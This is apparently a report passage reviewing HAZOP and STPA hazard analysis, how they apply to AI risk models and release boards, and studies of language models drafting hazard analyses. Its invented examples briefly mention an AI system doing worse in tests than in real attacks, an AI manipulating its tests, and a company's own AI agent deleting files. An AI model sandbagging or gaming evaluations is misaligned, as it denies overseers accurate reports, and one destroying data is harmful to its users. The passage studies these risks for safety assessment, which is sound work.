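Software can work through the grid, which avoids the problem of human fatigue. *Automated HAZOP revisited* (Taylor, 2017) reviews more than 30 years of using such programs, including several full-scale validation studies. Taylor found that combining the software with an ordinary HAZOP improved quality significantly and saved a limited but worthwhile amount of time. Taylor was assessing techniques from personal practice, and others have had worse results. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, report that only about 10–30% of the scenarios from one program were correct and useful, and that nobody had organised a trial comparing the competing programs. These programs relied on rules and past cases that engineers had entered, unlike the language models that researchers now use for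 hazard analysis.

### Did the team use the method properly?

Defenders of HAZOP reply that most missed scenarios result from incomplete studies, not from the method. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, argues that a competent team with accurate drawings will find nearly all major accident scenarios if it also studies start-up, shutdown and maintenance. It estimates that 70–80% of major accidents happen during these non-routine operations, and that more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited did not cover them well.

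At several sites, the consultancy also had two equally expert teams study the same unit. The teams' findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major scenarios that the other found. These figures are much more encouraging than the Indonesian ones, but they come from a company that sells HAZOPs.

Other evidence supports the point about operating modes. Rushton and colleagues found that the operators in their survey handled start-up, shutdown and maintenance inconsistently, and considered some of the procedures deficient. More than 30 years later, Process Improvement Institute's *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (2026) reports that US authorities have found the same problem, along with poor coverage of previous incidents and of damage such as corrosion. In MacGregor's third case, the what-if review covered equipment outside the HAZOP's scope and produced 29 further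 recommendations, some of which concerned two waste-oil systems that could contaminate each other and cause a tank to fail.

The worked example from New South Wales also covers only normal operation, and it says a full study might recommend more changes. Even so, "reverse flow" led the imaginary team to a shutdown hazard. As the distillation column cools, it sucks in air through a vent, which can form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapour when the plant starts up again.

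But scope cannot explain every missed scenario. The 5% figure shows how often one team missed something that the other found, and does not count scenarios that both missed. All eight Indonesian teams overlooked corrosion, even though it can happen during normal operation. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, by Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, treats the limits of human imagination and the coverage of operating modes as separate challenges, which fits the evidence better. The defence that HAZOP works when done properly is also little help to someone judging a finished study, because if most teams leave out the most dangerous operations, it applies to only a minority of studies.

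### Where a motivated team has room

If scope causes many of the omissions, it matters who sets it. Crawley recommends that the HAZOP leader agree the scope with the project team, including where the study starts and ends. This is practical because the project team has to carry out the resulting actions, but it also gives them a say in what the HAZOP team will not examine. In some of the companies that Rushton and colleagues surveyed, the person running a project could decide whether a modification needed a HAZOP at all. Small changes were easy to exempt, although there was little evidence that they were less dangerous.

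The choice of nodes also affects which scenarios a team finds. Some companies combine pipes and large vessels into "super nodes" to save time, but Primatech warns that this can cause teams to miss scenarios. A company that wanted a short list of problems could choose large nodes and say it did so to save time.

The team also doesn't have to use the whole grid. Crawley gives a grid for one drilling operation with 15 parameters and seven guide words, or 105 combinations. After discussion with the client, 39 remained, plus one with a question mark. Many of the removed combinations are meaningless, such as "reverse temperature". But they are removed before the team meets, so the team never discusses them.

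The team has the most discretion in judging which causes are credible. Under the New South Wales procedure, it can reject a cause as too unlikely or decide that the existing safeguards are sufficient, usually from experience and judgement. The team includes the design engineer, who the guidelines expect "will be concerned with project cost". Even when acting in good faith, a tired team with its sponsor's engineers in the room will find some causes less credible near the end of the day than it would have in the morning.

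A full record would let an outsider check these decisions, but teams often write down only the problems that need action. The worksheet for the hot oil node has no entry for reverse flow, so a reader cannot tell whether the team considered it and found nothing or never considered it. Rushton and colleagues concluded that incomplete records substantially undermine any attempt at quality assurance. A long record is not enough either. MacGregor found the same causes repeated many times in thick HAZOP reports.

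New South Wales has some protection against this. When a HAZOP is a condition of consent, the department normally has to approve the chair, and the company must keep complete records that the department can request. The report should also list the events for which the team decided to take no action. Requiring such a list would be useful in AI risk models too.

### Guide words on an AI risk model

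In the following invented example, a team applies the guide words to SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies. The model has no design intent, so the team substitutes the modelled attack, in which a criminal group uses AI to break into one company, encrypts its files and collects a ransom.

| Guide word | Element | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Ransom | The attackers want disruption and do not ask for money. |
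| More | Victims | One break-in at a software supplier reaches hundreds of companies. |
| Less | Benchmark score | The AI system does worse in tests than it would in a real attack. |
| As well as | Attacker | Several actors work together. One group sells access, another runs the attack and an employee helps them. |
| Part of | Attack steps | The group steals the files and fails to encrypt them, but demands money anyway. |
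| Reverse | Help from AI | The AI system makes mistakes that destroy the files, so paying the ransom cannot bring them back. |
| Other than | Attacker | There is no attacker. The company's own AI agent deletes the files during routine work. |

Some of these deviations would change the structure of the risk model. Suppose an attack has three steps and a single group has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, giving it a 12.5% chance overall. If three specialists work together and each has an 80% chance of succeeding at their own step, the overall chance is 51%. The number of actors also becomes harder to define, because groups that could never complete an attack alone now contribute to one.

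The guide word "other than" reveals a more basic problem with SaferAI's risk equation. The equation multiplies everything by the number of actors, so it estimates zero damage for an accident with no attacker, even if the company's own agent has damaged its files. The modellers would need a different equation for this kind of accident.

The example may overstate how well the method works. Murray and colleagues had already acknowledged that benchmark scores could understate what an AI system can do, and it is easy to pick a guide word that leads to a known gap. A fair test would give the guide words to people who had not read about the gaps and compare their list with one from a second group without guide words.

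### What is lost without a design intent

The team in the ransomware example had no design intent, so it had to measure deviations from an attack the modellers had chosen. This can reveal variations on that attack, such as partial success or extra participants, but is much less likely to reveal a scenario that has nothing in common with the nine SaferAI selected.

In principle, "other than" covers those as well, but "something other than this attack" only restates the original question of what else could happen, so it doesn't help the team answer it. On a plant, the specific guide words find many of the scenarios and the open-ended ones catch the rest. For a general-purpose AI system, the team would have to rely mostly on the open-ended ones, which Rushton and colleagues considered hard to do justice to.

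A team applying HAZOP to a general-purpose AI system also can't tell when it has finished. With pipes, the team can check that it has highlighted every one on a drawing, but there is no equivalent drawing of the ways people could use the AI system.

According to the Ministry of Defence's guidance, HAZOP mainly looks for single failures. A plant team can reasonably dismiss an accident that requires three unrelated safeguards to fail in the same hour, but an attacker may try to make all three fail at once. The usual idea of a credible deviation is therefore too narrow for deliberate misuse.

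HAZOP should fit better where someone has specified what a part of the system must do. The New South Wales guidelines describe a version, sometimes called CHAZOP, for computers that control a plant. It looks for problems such as one failed circuit card cutting off several control channels at once. The same approach could work for an AI developer's safeguards. If a filter should block requests for help with malware, the guide word "no" could mean that an update has switched it off, "part of" that it works only in English, and "as well as" that it also blocks people who are defending a network. The method would also suit an AI agent with a narrow job and fixed permissions, because what it must do is also specified.

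Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, include HAZOP among the methods that could help developers of systems built on large language models find risks before release, but they do not carry one out. In the closest thing to a trial that they report, researchers went through a catalogue of more than 100 general strategies for reducing risk, looking for ones that might help with a system that sometimes made things up. They judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, which had already considered or adopted another 31%. This mildly supports the idea that a fixed list of prompts can help people think of things they have missed. But these prompts suggested remedies for a problem the developers already knew about, whereas HAZOP is meant to identify problems.

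## What does STPA find that other hazard analyses miss?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every part of a system works as its designers intended. An STPA team asks how the commands that keep a system safe, such as "close the valve" or "withdraw the product", could lead to harm, whereas a HAZOP team asks how conditions in a plant could depart from the design. Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the method in the early 2000s. Engineers use it widely in aviation, defence and car-making, and less in the chemical industry.

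### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Leveson points out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that the plant's safety equipment worked as designed until the vessels burst.

The operators were restarting the plant after maintenance and warming the reactor with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst pellets inside, because tests had once shown this. The composition of the pellets had changed since then, but nobody had repeated the tests. The two did react, and gas built up. When liquid then rose too high in a connected vessel, an automatic system closed the route to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare but trapped the gas. Meanwhile, the operators thought the reactor was starting up too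 slowly and added more heat. Nothing showed them how fast the temperature was rising.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) give shorter examples in their *STPA Handbook*. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, sensors in the legs gave a false signal. Engineers could have expected this signal, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In Washington state, a car rental company installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled cars while ferries were carrying them, so nobody could drive them off at the other end.

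One could argue that the design failed in each case. That is partly a dispute about words, but it has practical consequences. An analyst who builds a fault tree from a list of parts and their failure rates is unlikely to include a valve that closes exactly when it should. HAZOP does better, as Leveson acknowledges, because it covers deviations as well as failures. The team in the New South Wales example noticed that a controller working as intended would overheat a furnace. But that scenario began with a broken pump, and Moerdijk had no such failure to start from.

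### The four steps

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person, a program or a committee, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about its condition. It chooses commands based on its model of that condition, which Leveson calls the process model. The Moerdijk operators' process model did not include a reaction between the ethylbenzene and the pellets, so adding heat seemed sensible to them.

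An STPA has four steps:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid, such as deaths or the destruction of a plant, and the hazards that could cause them. STPA defines a hazard narrowly, as a system state that leads to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. Draw the control structure. This is a diagram of who or what controls what, with an arrow for every command and every kind of feedback.
3. Take each command and ask when it would create a hazard. The answers are called unsafe control actions.
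4. Work out why each unsafe control action might happen, and why a correct command might have no effect. The answers are called loss scenarios.

There are four kinds of unsafe control action: the controller does not give a needed command, gives a wrong or harmful one, gives one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops one too soon or continues it too long.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024) also sorts loss scenarios into four groups: the controller behaves wrongly, it receives wrong feedback or none, its command never arrives, or the process it controls behaves wrongly. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping its services running.

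The questions in step 3 cover every way a listed command could be unsafe, much as HAZOP's grid covers every deviation. But the team will not ask these questions about a command missing from the diagram, and someone still has to think of the causes in step 4.

### A release board that can suspend a model

In this invented example, an AI company has a release board that can suspend a model after release. Evaluators send the board test results, and support teams send it incident reports. The board sends suspension orders to the company's engineers and to a cloud provider that also runs the model for customers.

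The company wants to avoid two losses: harm from cyberattacks carried out with the model's help, and harm to people who rely on services built on the model. The hazard for the first loss is that the model is publicly available while it gives substantial help with serious attacks. The hazard for the second is that an essential service has no working model to use.

| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
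|---|---|---|
| Not given | The board leaves the model available although it gives substantial help with attacks. | Help with attacks |
| Given wrongly | The board suspends only the newest version, and customers go back to an older one with the same fault. | Help with attacks |
| Mistimed | The board suspends the model the day before a hospital's replacement is ready. | No working model |
| Wrong duration | The board ends the suspension before anyone has tested the repaired safeguards. | Help with attacks |

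In step 4, the team asks why the board might leave a dangerous model available. The evaluators may have tested the model without the search and coding tools that customers can give it, so it scored below the company's threshold. Or the board may never hear about the incidents. Suppose three regional support teams each report a type of complaint to the board only after receiving ten in a month. If each team gets eight complaints about the same kind of attack that month, the board hears about none of the 24. The board might also have all this information and still wait because its rules require proof of harm. Finally, the board might order a suspension that takes only partial effect because the cloud provider's contract gives the provider 30 days to comply.

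The support teams in this example all follow their instructions. An analyst looking for faults might think of a careless employee or a broken reporting form, but could easily miss a threshold that works as written. Somebody has to add up the regional counts, and more training for the support teams would not help.

SaferAI's cyber models would miss all of these scenarios, because none of the steps in them is a decision by the developer.

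### Does STPA find everything the older methods find?

Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared STPA with fault trees, HAZOP and other established methods. They say that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causal scenarios the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. For details, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops.

#### The fertiliser plant

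Jamal and colleagues (2022) made the comparison of STPA with HAZOP that Leveson considers the most scientific. They studied the unit that removes carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP that produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One cause, which the HAZOP team had missed, was that the design did not cut off a supply of seal gas when a reactor called the methanator shut down.

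A separate STPA team then analysed the same unit, using only information from before the plant opened. Its members knew nothing about the fire, but they found its cause and the right correction. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the plant less well.

Both teams found physical problems such as a blocked valve. According to Leveson, the HAZOP results did not adequately address missing feedback, conflicting commands from different controllers, or operators' mistaken assumptions about the automation.

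This is good evidence that STPA can find a real scenario that competent people have overlooked, but much weaker evidence that STPA is better overall. The main test was a cause that the HAZOP team had already missed, so HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA on it. No one knows how many other accidents the 436 actions prevented. A fairer trial would use both methods on several plants before they open, then compare the findings with what goes wrong.

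#### Twenty-one students

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, the analyst lists how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next.

The researchers trained 21 students and split them into three groups. The students had to identify safety requirements for the software that controlled train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time.

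| Method | Share of all requirements | Share of types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA and produced 36% more requirements. The groups had two hours for each task, so those using STPA may have run out of time.

The first column of results only compares how many requirements each method produced. Its figures add up to 100%, so either no two methods produced the same requirement or the researchers counted repeats. The range of types is better evidence, and STPA was only slightly ahead of FMEA on that measure. Each group wrote one joint report per system, so the results come from only nine reports, three for each method.

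#### Automatic brakes

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found little difference between the two. One researcher applied STPA to a system that brakes a car automatically to avoid a collision, and another applied FMEA without having seen the STPA results. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21. By the researchers' count, 13 were on both lists, nine were only on the STPA list and eight were only on the FMEA list. (Two STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each. Counted from the STPA side, 11 had a match and 11 did not.)

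Only the STPA analyst found that the car might brake unnecessarily, which follows naturally from asking when a command would be harmful. Only the FMEA analyst found that an attacker could impersonate a sensor. The study, published about three months before the *STPA Handbook*, contradicts the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods find.

The STPA list gave more detailed causes than the FMEA list, and it included hazards missing from the FMEA list that arise from interactions between components. But FMEA did about as well as STPA on software hazards, which Leveson and Thomas regard as a particular weakness of the older methods.

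#### How much weight these studies can bear

The braking study used one analyst for each method, so we can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, while the STPA analyst had about five years in research. A supporter of STPA could reasonably take this as a good result, since a relative newcomer matched a veteran. Leveson makes a similar point about published comparisons with HAZOP, in which the HAZOP teams are usually experts and the STPA teams are often beginners. The fertiliser study avoided this difference in experience by using experienced people for both methods.

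The involvement of STPA's developers also matters. Sulaman and colleagues noted that earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA came from people who had created STPA or helped to develop it. John Thomas, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, appears to be a co-author of the fertiliser study. A student in Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's research group was developing software for STPA. The study on automatic brakes has the weakest visible ties to STPA's developers of the three, and it shows the smallest advantage for STPA. Three studies are too few to establish a pattern, but these ties are a reason to give less weight to the more favourable results.

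The evidence on how long STPA takes is also mixed. It took less than half as long as HAZOP at the fertiliser plant, about as long as FMEA in the braking study and longer than both alternatives in the student experiment.

STPA is therefore hard to justify as a complete replacement for older methods. The case for using it alongside them is stronger, because it prompts people to ask about feedback, timing and conflicting commands more than the older methods do. The braking study supports this, since either method alone would have missed at least eight hazards.

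### What happened at Google

Google has used STPA on systems that consist almost entirely of software. Falzone and Thomas (2021), quoted in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), describe an early pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They concluded that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if Google had done it at the start. This judgement was made with hindsight, but it is about real incidents and not just the number of hazards listed.

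Google's 2024 article describes an outage. A program checked how much of its quota of computing resources each service was using, and reduced any quota that seemed too large. In 2021 it received incorrect information about a critical service and calculated a new quota far below what the service needed. The system waited several weeks before applying the change so that someone could step in, but nobody received a warning that the change was coming. The cut then caused a significant outage.

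The unsafe control action was a quota cut that left a service without enough resources. Both causes were problems with feedback, first to the program and then to the engineers. Google's engineers had worked hard on calculating quotas but understood less about the information used in the calculation. They say they have since used STPA to anticipate similar problems in many other systems, though they do not claim it predicted this outage.

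Google reports finding hundreds of scenarios through analyses that each took weeks of engineers' time. The benefit is hard to measure because Google fixed the problems before they caused outages, and nobody can know how many outages would otherwise have happened.

STPA is difficult to learn. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus describes a two-day workshop in which participants tried to draw control structures for their own systems. They made a good start, but two days was too short to teach them the right level of detail. Only about half of those who registered came, and most attendees did not try STPA on their own systems afterwards. A later three-day workshop covered all the steps.

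Google uses STPA and did not invent it, but it is not entirely independent. Thomas co-wrote the report on the pilot and ran a joint workshop session with two Google employees, Klein and Holthaus (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*). Google is a little more cautious on its current web page about the subject than in the 2024 article, and describes itself as "exploring" the theory of accidents behind STPA.

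### Does it suit AI?

STPA depends less than HAZOP on a full specification of what a system is meant to do, and a general-purpose AI system has no such specification. The analyst can draw the neural network as a single box and concentrate on the people, programs and rules around it, whose responsibilities are easier to describe. The diagram can also be small. Holthaus says Google's diagrams usually have 10 to 15 boxes, and gives an example with only four that immediately revealed missing feedback.

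Several researchers have tried STPA on AI. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) uses case studies of narrow AI systems to show how unsafe control actions could lead to losses. Ayvali (2025) applied STPA to the wider process of developing AI. Mylius applied it to a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough, and reported that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

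These demonstrations make it plausible that STPA is useful for AI, but they do not measure how much it adds. An AI developer could run a test like the one at the fertiliser plant. It would give the original design documents for several past systems, some with incidents and some without, to two teams that did not know what happened later. One team would use STPA and the other would simply discuss what might go wrong. If only the STPA team found the causes of the incidents, that would be much better evidence for STPA than any existing study of AI provides.

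STPA is less helpful for finding out what attackers might do. Leveson argues that it covers deliberate harm as well as accidents, because it looks for every scenario that leads to a loss, intended or not. An STPA team could ask how a criminal might block the release board's order or flood its support teams with false complaints. But the team would not learn from the four questions about commands which criminal groups exist, which targets they prefer or how an AI system would help them. A risk model still needs something like SaferAI's grid of actors, targets and attacks for that.

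If an AI system manipulated its tests, the board would misunderstand the system even if the evaluators reported their results accurately. STPA prompts the team to ask how the feedback could be wrong, but someone on the team has to know that AI systems can manipulate tests to identify this cause.

Sometimes there is no controller. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can run a copy, and the release board cannot suspend it. The diagram would have no arrow from the board to those copies. The team would have to treat publication as an irreversible command and ask when giving it would be unsafe.

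### From scenarios to probabilities

STPA does not produce probabilities. In Leveson's theory, risk depends on how well the controls can keep a system within safe limits, rather than on the probability and severity of failures. Leveson and Thomas also argue that people and software do not fail at random, so an analyst cannot give them a failure rate as they would for a pump. Sulaman and colleagues add that STPA has no step for ranking hazards by severity. The lack of probabilities and rankings makes it harder for a regulator to compare a risk with a limit, or for a company with 300 scenarios and time to deal with ten to choose which ten.

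However, a modeller can use an STPA team's findings to correct the structure of a quantitative model. In another invented example, a risk model includes the event "a dangerous AI system stays available". The evaluators fail to notice a danger 10% of the time, and incident reports fail to reveal it 20% of the time. The modeller assumes that the two failures are independent and multiplies their probabilities to get 2%.

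An STPA team then finds that the support staff use the evaluators' list of known dangers to decide which complaints to pass on. If the evaluators have missed a danger, the staff will probably ignore complaints about it. Experts estimate that incident reports would fail in 80% of such cases, so the probability rises to 0.10 × 0.80, or 8%. The team also finds that a suspension may not reach the cloud provider in time. If this happens in 5% of the remaining cases, the total is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.05, or 12.6%, which is more than six times the original figure.

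STPA scenarios often overlap. Two of them may describe the same accident from the point of view of different controllers, so a modeller who adds up the scenarios' frequencies may count that accident twice. It is safer to group the scenarios under an event they share, such as "the board does not learn of the danger", and estimate the probability of that event.

Some findings can be checked directly, so they do not need a probability. A test could have shown whether the pellets at Moerdijk reacted with ethylbenzene. Someone can read the cloud provider's contract to see whether it has a 30-day clause, which is faster and more accurate than asking experts to estimate the probability.

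### Who lists the losses and draws the diagram?

An analyst with a stake in the answer can influence an STPA from the first step, listing losses, because the team then looks only for hazards that could cause a listed loss. The AI company in the release-board example could list only its own losses, such as fines and damage to its reputation. The analysis would then leave out harm to strangers that never became public. A campaigner against the company could leave out the harm that suspending the model does to people who rely on it. No suspension would then count as unsafe, even an unnecessary one, and the analysis could only recommend more and longer suspensions.

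A company can also exclude scenarios by where it draws the diagram's boundary. If it leaves out the cloud provider, the analysis won't include the scenario with the 30-day clause. Leveson's diagram for Moerdijk goes up through Shell's management to the Dutch regulators. The regulators' annual inspections mainly checked that Shell had the right documented procedures, with a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them. A company analysing its own plant might stop the diagram at its own management, and could defend this by saying it has no control over the regulators.

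If the whole AI company is a single box, the diagram cannot show that its sales and safety teams give the engineers conflicting orders. Holthaus found that even people with no reason to hide anything struggle to choose the right level of detail, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a company chose the wrong level to hide something or by mistake.

Leveson suggests reducing the temptation by starting the analysis early. Changing a finished design is expensive, so by that stage there is strong pressure not to find any major problems. STPA does not need a detailed design, so a team can start it while changes are still cheap. An AI company could likewise analyse its suspension procedure months before it has a model to release, when no launch date depends on the result.

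An outsider can also check an STPA more easily than a long HAZOP report. Each scenario traces back to a command, a hazard and a loss, and a reviewer can read the list of losses and the diagram in a few minutes. Someone who knows the company might quickly notice that a loss or an arrow is missing. The reviewer should also see the full table of unsafe control actions, including the empty cells, because an analyst can remove a whole group of scenarios by deciding that a command is never unsafe.

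## Can language models carry out a hazard analysis?

A language model can fill in a HAZOP worksheet or a table of unsafe control actions in minutes, and most of the entries will look plausible. It is much less clear whether models find scenarios that a competent human team would miss. Most studies have checked whether a model's entries make sense or resemble an expert's, and a list can pass both checks while leaving out the worst accident.

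### Many small questions

No one can fully answer a question as broad as "What could go wrong with this system?" HAZOP and STPA replace it with hundreds of narrow questions, such as what could cause reverse flow in one pipe, or what happens if a controller gives one command too late. Each answer has its own place in a table and is linked to part of the design. Software can therefore generate the questions, and a reviewer can check the answers one at a time.

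The number of cases to analyze is another reason to automate. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small system with 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions, four for each command, and 320 loss scenarios.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) divides the hazard analysis between a language model and ordinary software. The software creates a blank for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each blank or explain why it does not apply, so it can't skip a combination. But the model also proposes the losses, hazards and control structure from an engineer's short description. If a controller is missing at that stage, the software creates no blanks for it.

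*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a model given a narrow task can leave out hazards that it would otherwise report. A model asked only what happens if a valve closes late might not mention that the valve is the wrong type.

### Who writes the first draft?

Usually the model drafts the analysis and people review it. The US National Reactor Innovation Center's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the center in which an AI tool drafted a chapter of a nuclear safety analysis. Expert reviewers judged the chapter an acceptable technical first draft, even though the government's cloud service limited the choice of models.

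People can also go first and use the model to look for gaps. *HARNESS* (2025) presents such a system for US Department of Energy sites. An expert submits a plan for a dangerous job, and the system produces a report meant to help the expert spot overlooked hazards.

A third arrangement checks several models' analyses against each other. Tetteh and colleagues' tool can run the same analysis through different models and show an engineer where the results differ. Differences in wording make this difficult. An early version reported total disagreement when the models had only used different names for the same controller. The current version compares the words in each entry and still fails to recognize many paraphrases.

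### Three measures that are easily confused

Suppose a team of experts lists 40 hazards for a plant, and a language model then analyses the same plant.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hazards the model lists | 200 |
| Expert-listed hazards it recovers | 30 of 40 |
| Real hazards it finds that the experts missed | 3 |

The first figure, the number of items a model produces, is the least informative. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) used GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, to analyse an app that recommends walking trails. The model listed 1,159 hazards, but only 50 remained after the researchers merged similar ones with its help. The count can also just reflect the instructions. GPT-4o wrote 50 unsafe control actions for Raeisdanaei and colleagues because they had asked for 50.

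Recovering the experts' hazards is more impressive, but the value of that result depends on how complete their list is. The Indonesian HAZOP teams described earlier found only 29% of the agreed scenarios on average, so a model could match one team's list exactly and still miss most of the scenarios. A real hazard that the model found and the experts missed might even count as an error.

Only the third figure shows that the model has made the analysis more complete. It is also the hardest to obtain, because someone has to establish that the extra hazards are real. A past accident could show this, as the hydrogen fire did in the fertiliser-plant study of STPA. However, a famous accident may appear in the language model's training data, so a fair test would need accidents that are unpublished or more recent than that data.

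### What the studies found

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same plant drawing and compared their worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19–37% of their scenarios were valid. A worksheet could evidently score high by reading like an expert's, even when the accidents in it made no sense. Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, but at most about 13 of those would have been valid.

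Raeisdanaei and colleagues got much better results with GPT-4o on STPA. Human reviewers judged 39 of its 50 unsafe control actions and 49 of its 50 loss scenarios to be both correct and useful. However, the diagram showed an aircraft's wheel brakes, and 22 of the loss scenarios concerned hazards from other examples in the *STPA Handbook*, such as a satellite that fails to collect data. The reviewers counted all 22 as useful. Without them, the loss scenario score falls to 27 out of 50. The handbook is also public, so GPT-4o may have seen the wheel brake example in training.

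In another test, the same researchers asked the model which hazards could lead to which losses. It suggested some links missing from the handbook, such as one between exposing a non-patient to radiation and injury to a non-patient. This was a real structural omission, but the hazard and the loss were both already listed. Hong and colleagues also reported that the model suggested hazards they would not have thought of themselves, such as the app sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas. They had no second team working without a model, so nobody knows whether other people would have thought of these hazards.

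The largest test comes from the car industry. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases of unintended acceleration from real safety analyses and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. The models were given the fault and the traffic situation, so they did not have to identify the fault. They had to describe the resulting accident, say who was in danger and rate the risk.

On a scale from 0 to 1, most models scored above 0.9 for identifying the people in danger, but none scored above 0.2 for matching the experts' account of how the accident would unfold in the given situation. The models often left out details such as a bend or a slippery road. They were also poor at choosing the overall risk class, and a few hand-written rules did better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

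The most worrying error was wrongly putting a case in the lowest class, which requires no special safety measures. The models did this with 15% of the cases that belonged in a higher class, and with 41% when the researchers asked them to write out their reasoning first. Letting models add scenarios is therefore safer than letting them screen scenarios out, because a poor suggestion wastes a reviewer's time, but wrongly dismissing a serious scenario can remove it from the analysis.

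Other results are mixed too. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) found weaknesses in analyses that ChatGPT and Gemini carried out alone, using STPA and one other method. Ioannis Dokas published a benchmark of language models for hazard analysis, *From hallucinations to hazards*, in Safety Science in 2026. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that the benchmark found large differences between categories of hazard, but credits the finding to someone other than Dokas.

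Many of these figures describe old models. Wu and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, and Tetteh and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 for part of their work. But neither study repeated Lee and colleagues' HAZOP test, so the 19–37% figure from that test is a poor guide to what current models can do. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) reports a system that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. Liang and Sin relied on experts' qualitative judgements to evaluate it because few industrial HAZOPs are available for comparison.

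### Does a draft narrow the search?

Siddique argues that reviewing a language model's draft can make people worse at finding hazards. The draft suggests which kinds of hazard are relevant. Reviewers then spend most of their time checking the hazards it lists, and doubt themselves when they think of one that isn't listed. Managers may also cut the time for the analysis because the draft took only minutes.

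In Siddique's example, a person working alone finds 85% of the hazards and a model finds 65%. The four effects leave a person reviewing the model's draft with 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10%, of their normal ability. The reviewer finds roughly 9% of the hazards that the model missed, so together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09, or 68%, which is less than the person would find alone. If the person makes a list first and the model looks for gaps, the total is 90%. If people and the model work separately and combine their lists, it is 88%.

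Siddique chose these inputs as illustrations and did not measure them, so the calculation shows how a draft could do harm but not how often this happens. The comparison is also uneven, because the 88% is for three human analysts and the 68% is for one. With three reviewers, the formula for reviewing a draft gives 73%. The 90% is based on the person losing no time, although Siddique expects time pressure in that arrangement too. If that pressure made the person 15% less effective, the total would fall to 81%, which is also worse than the person working alone.

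None of the studies above compared analysts who had seen a draft with analysts who had not, so the evidence for narrowing comes from other kinds of work. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes a study of clinicians in 13 US states. Accurate AI advice raised their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

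These experiments mostly concern wrong answers that people could see. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) comes closer to hazard analysis because its participants had to think of new ideas. Designers who looked at AI-generated images while sketching a chatbot's avatar stuck more closely to existing ideas than designers who used ordinary sources of inspiration or none.

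However, safety engineers may be less likely than the general public to accept a bad draft. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people relying too much on AI and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that suited their jobs. Studies that did find over-reliance among such experts had much weaker evidence for it. Missing entries are still harder for an expert to spot than wrong ones, because there is no text to check.

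An experiment could settle much of this. Half the analysts would see the model's draft before listing hazards themselves, and half would see it afterwards. The researchers would then count the real hazards each group found that were not in the draft. Until someone runs this experiment, asking analysts to write their own list first is a sensible precaution.

### Choosing a convenient draft

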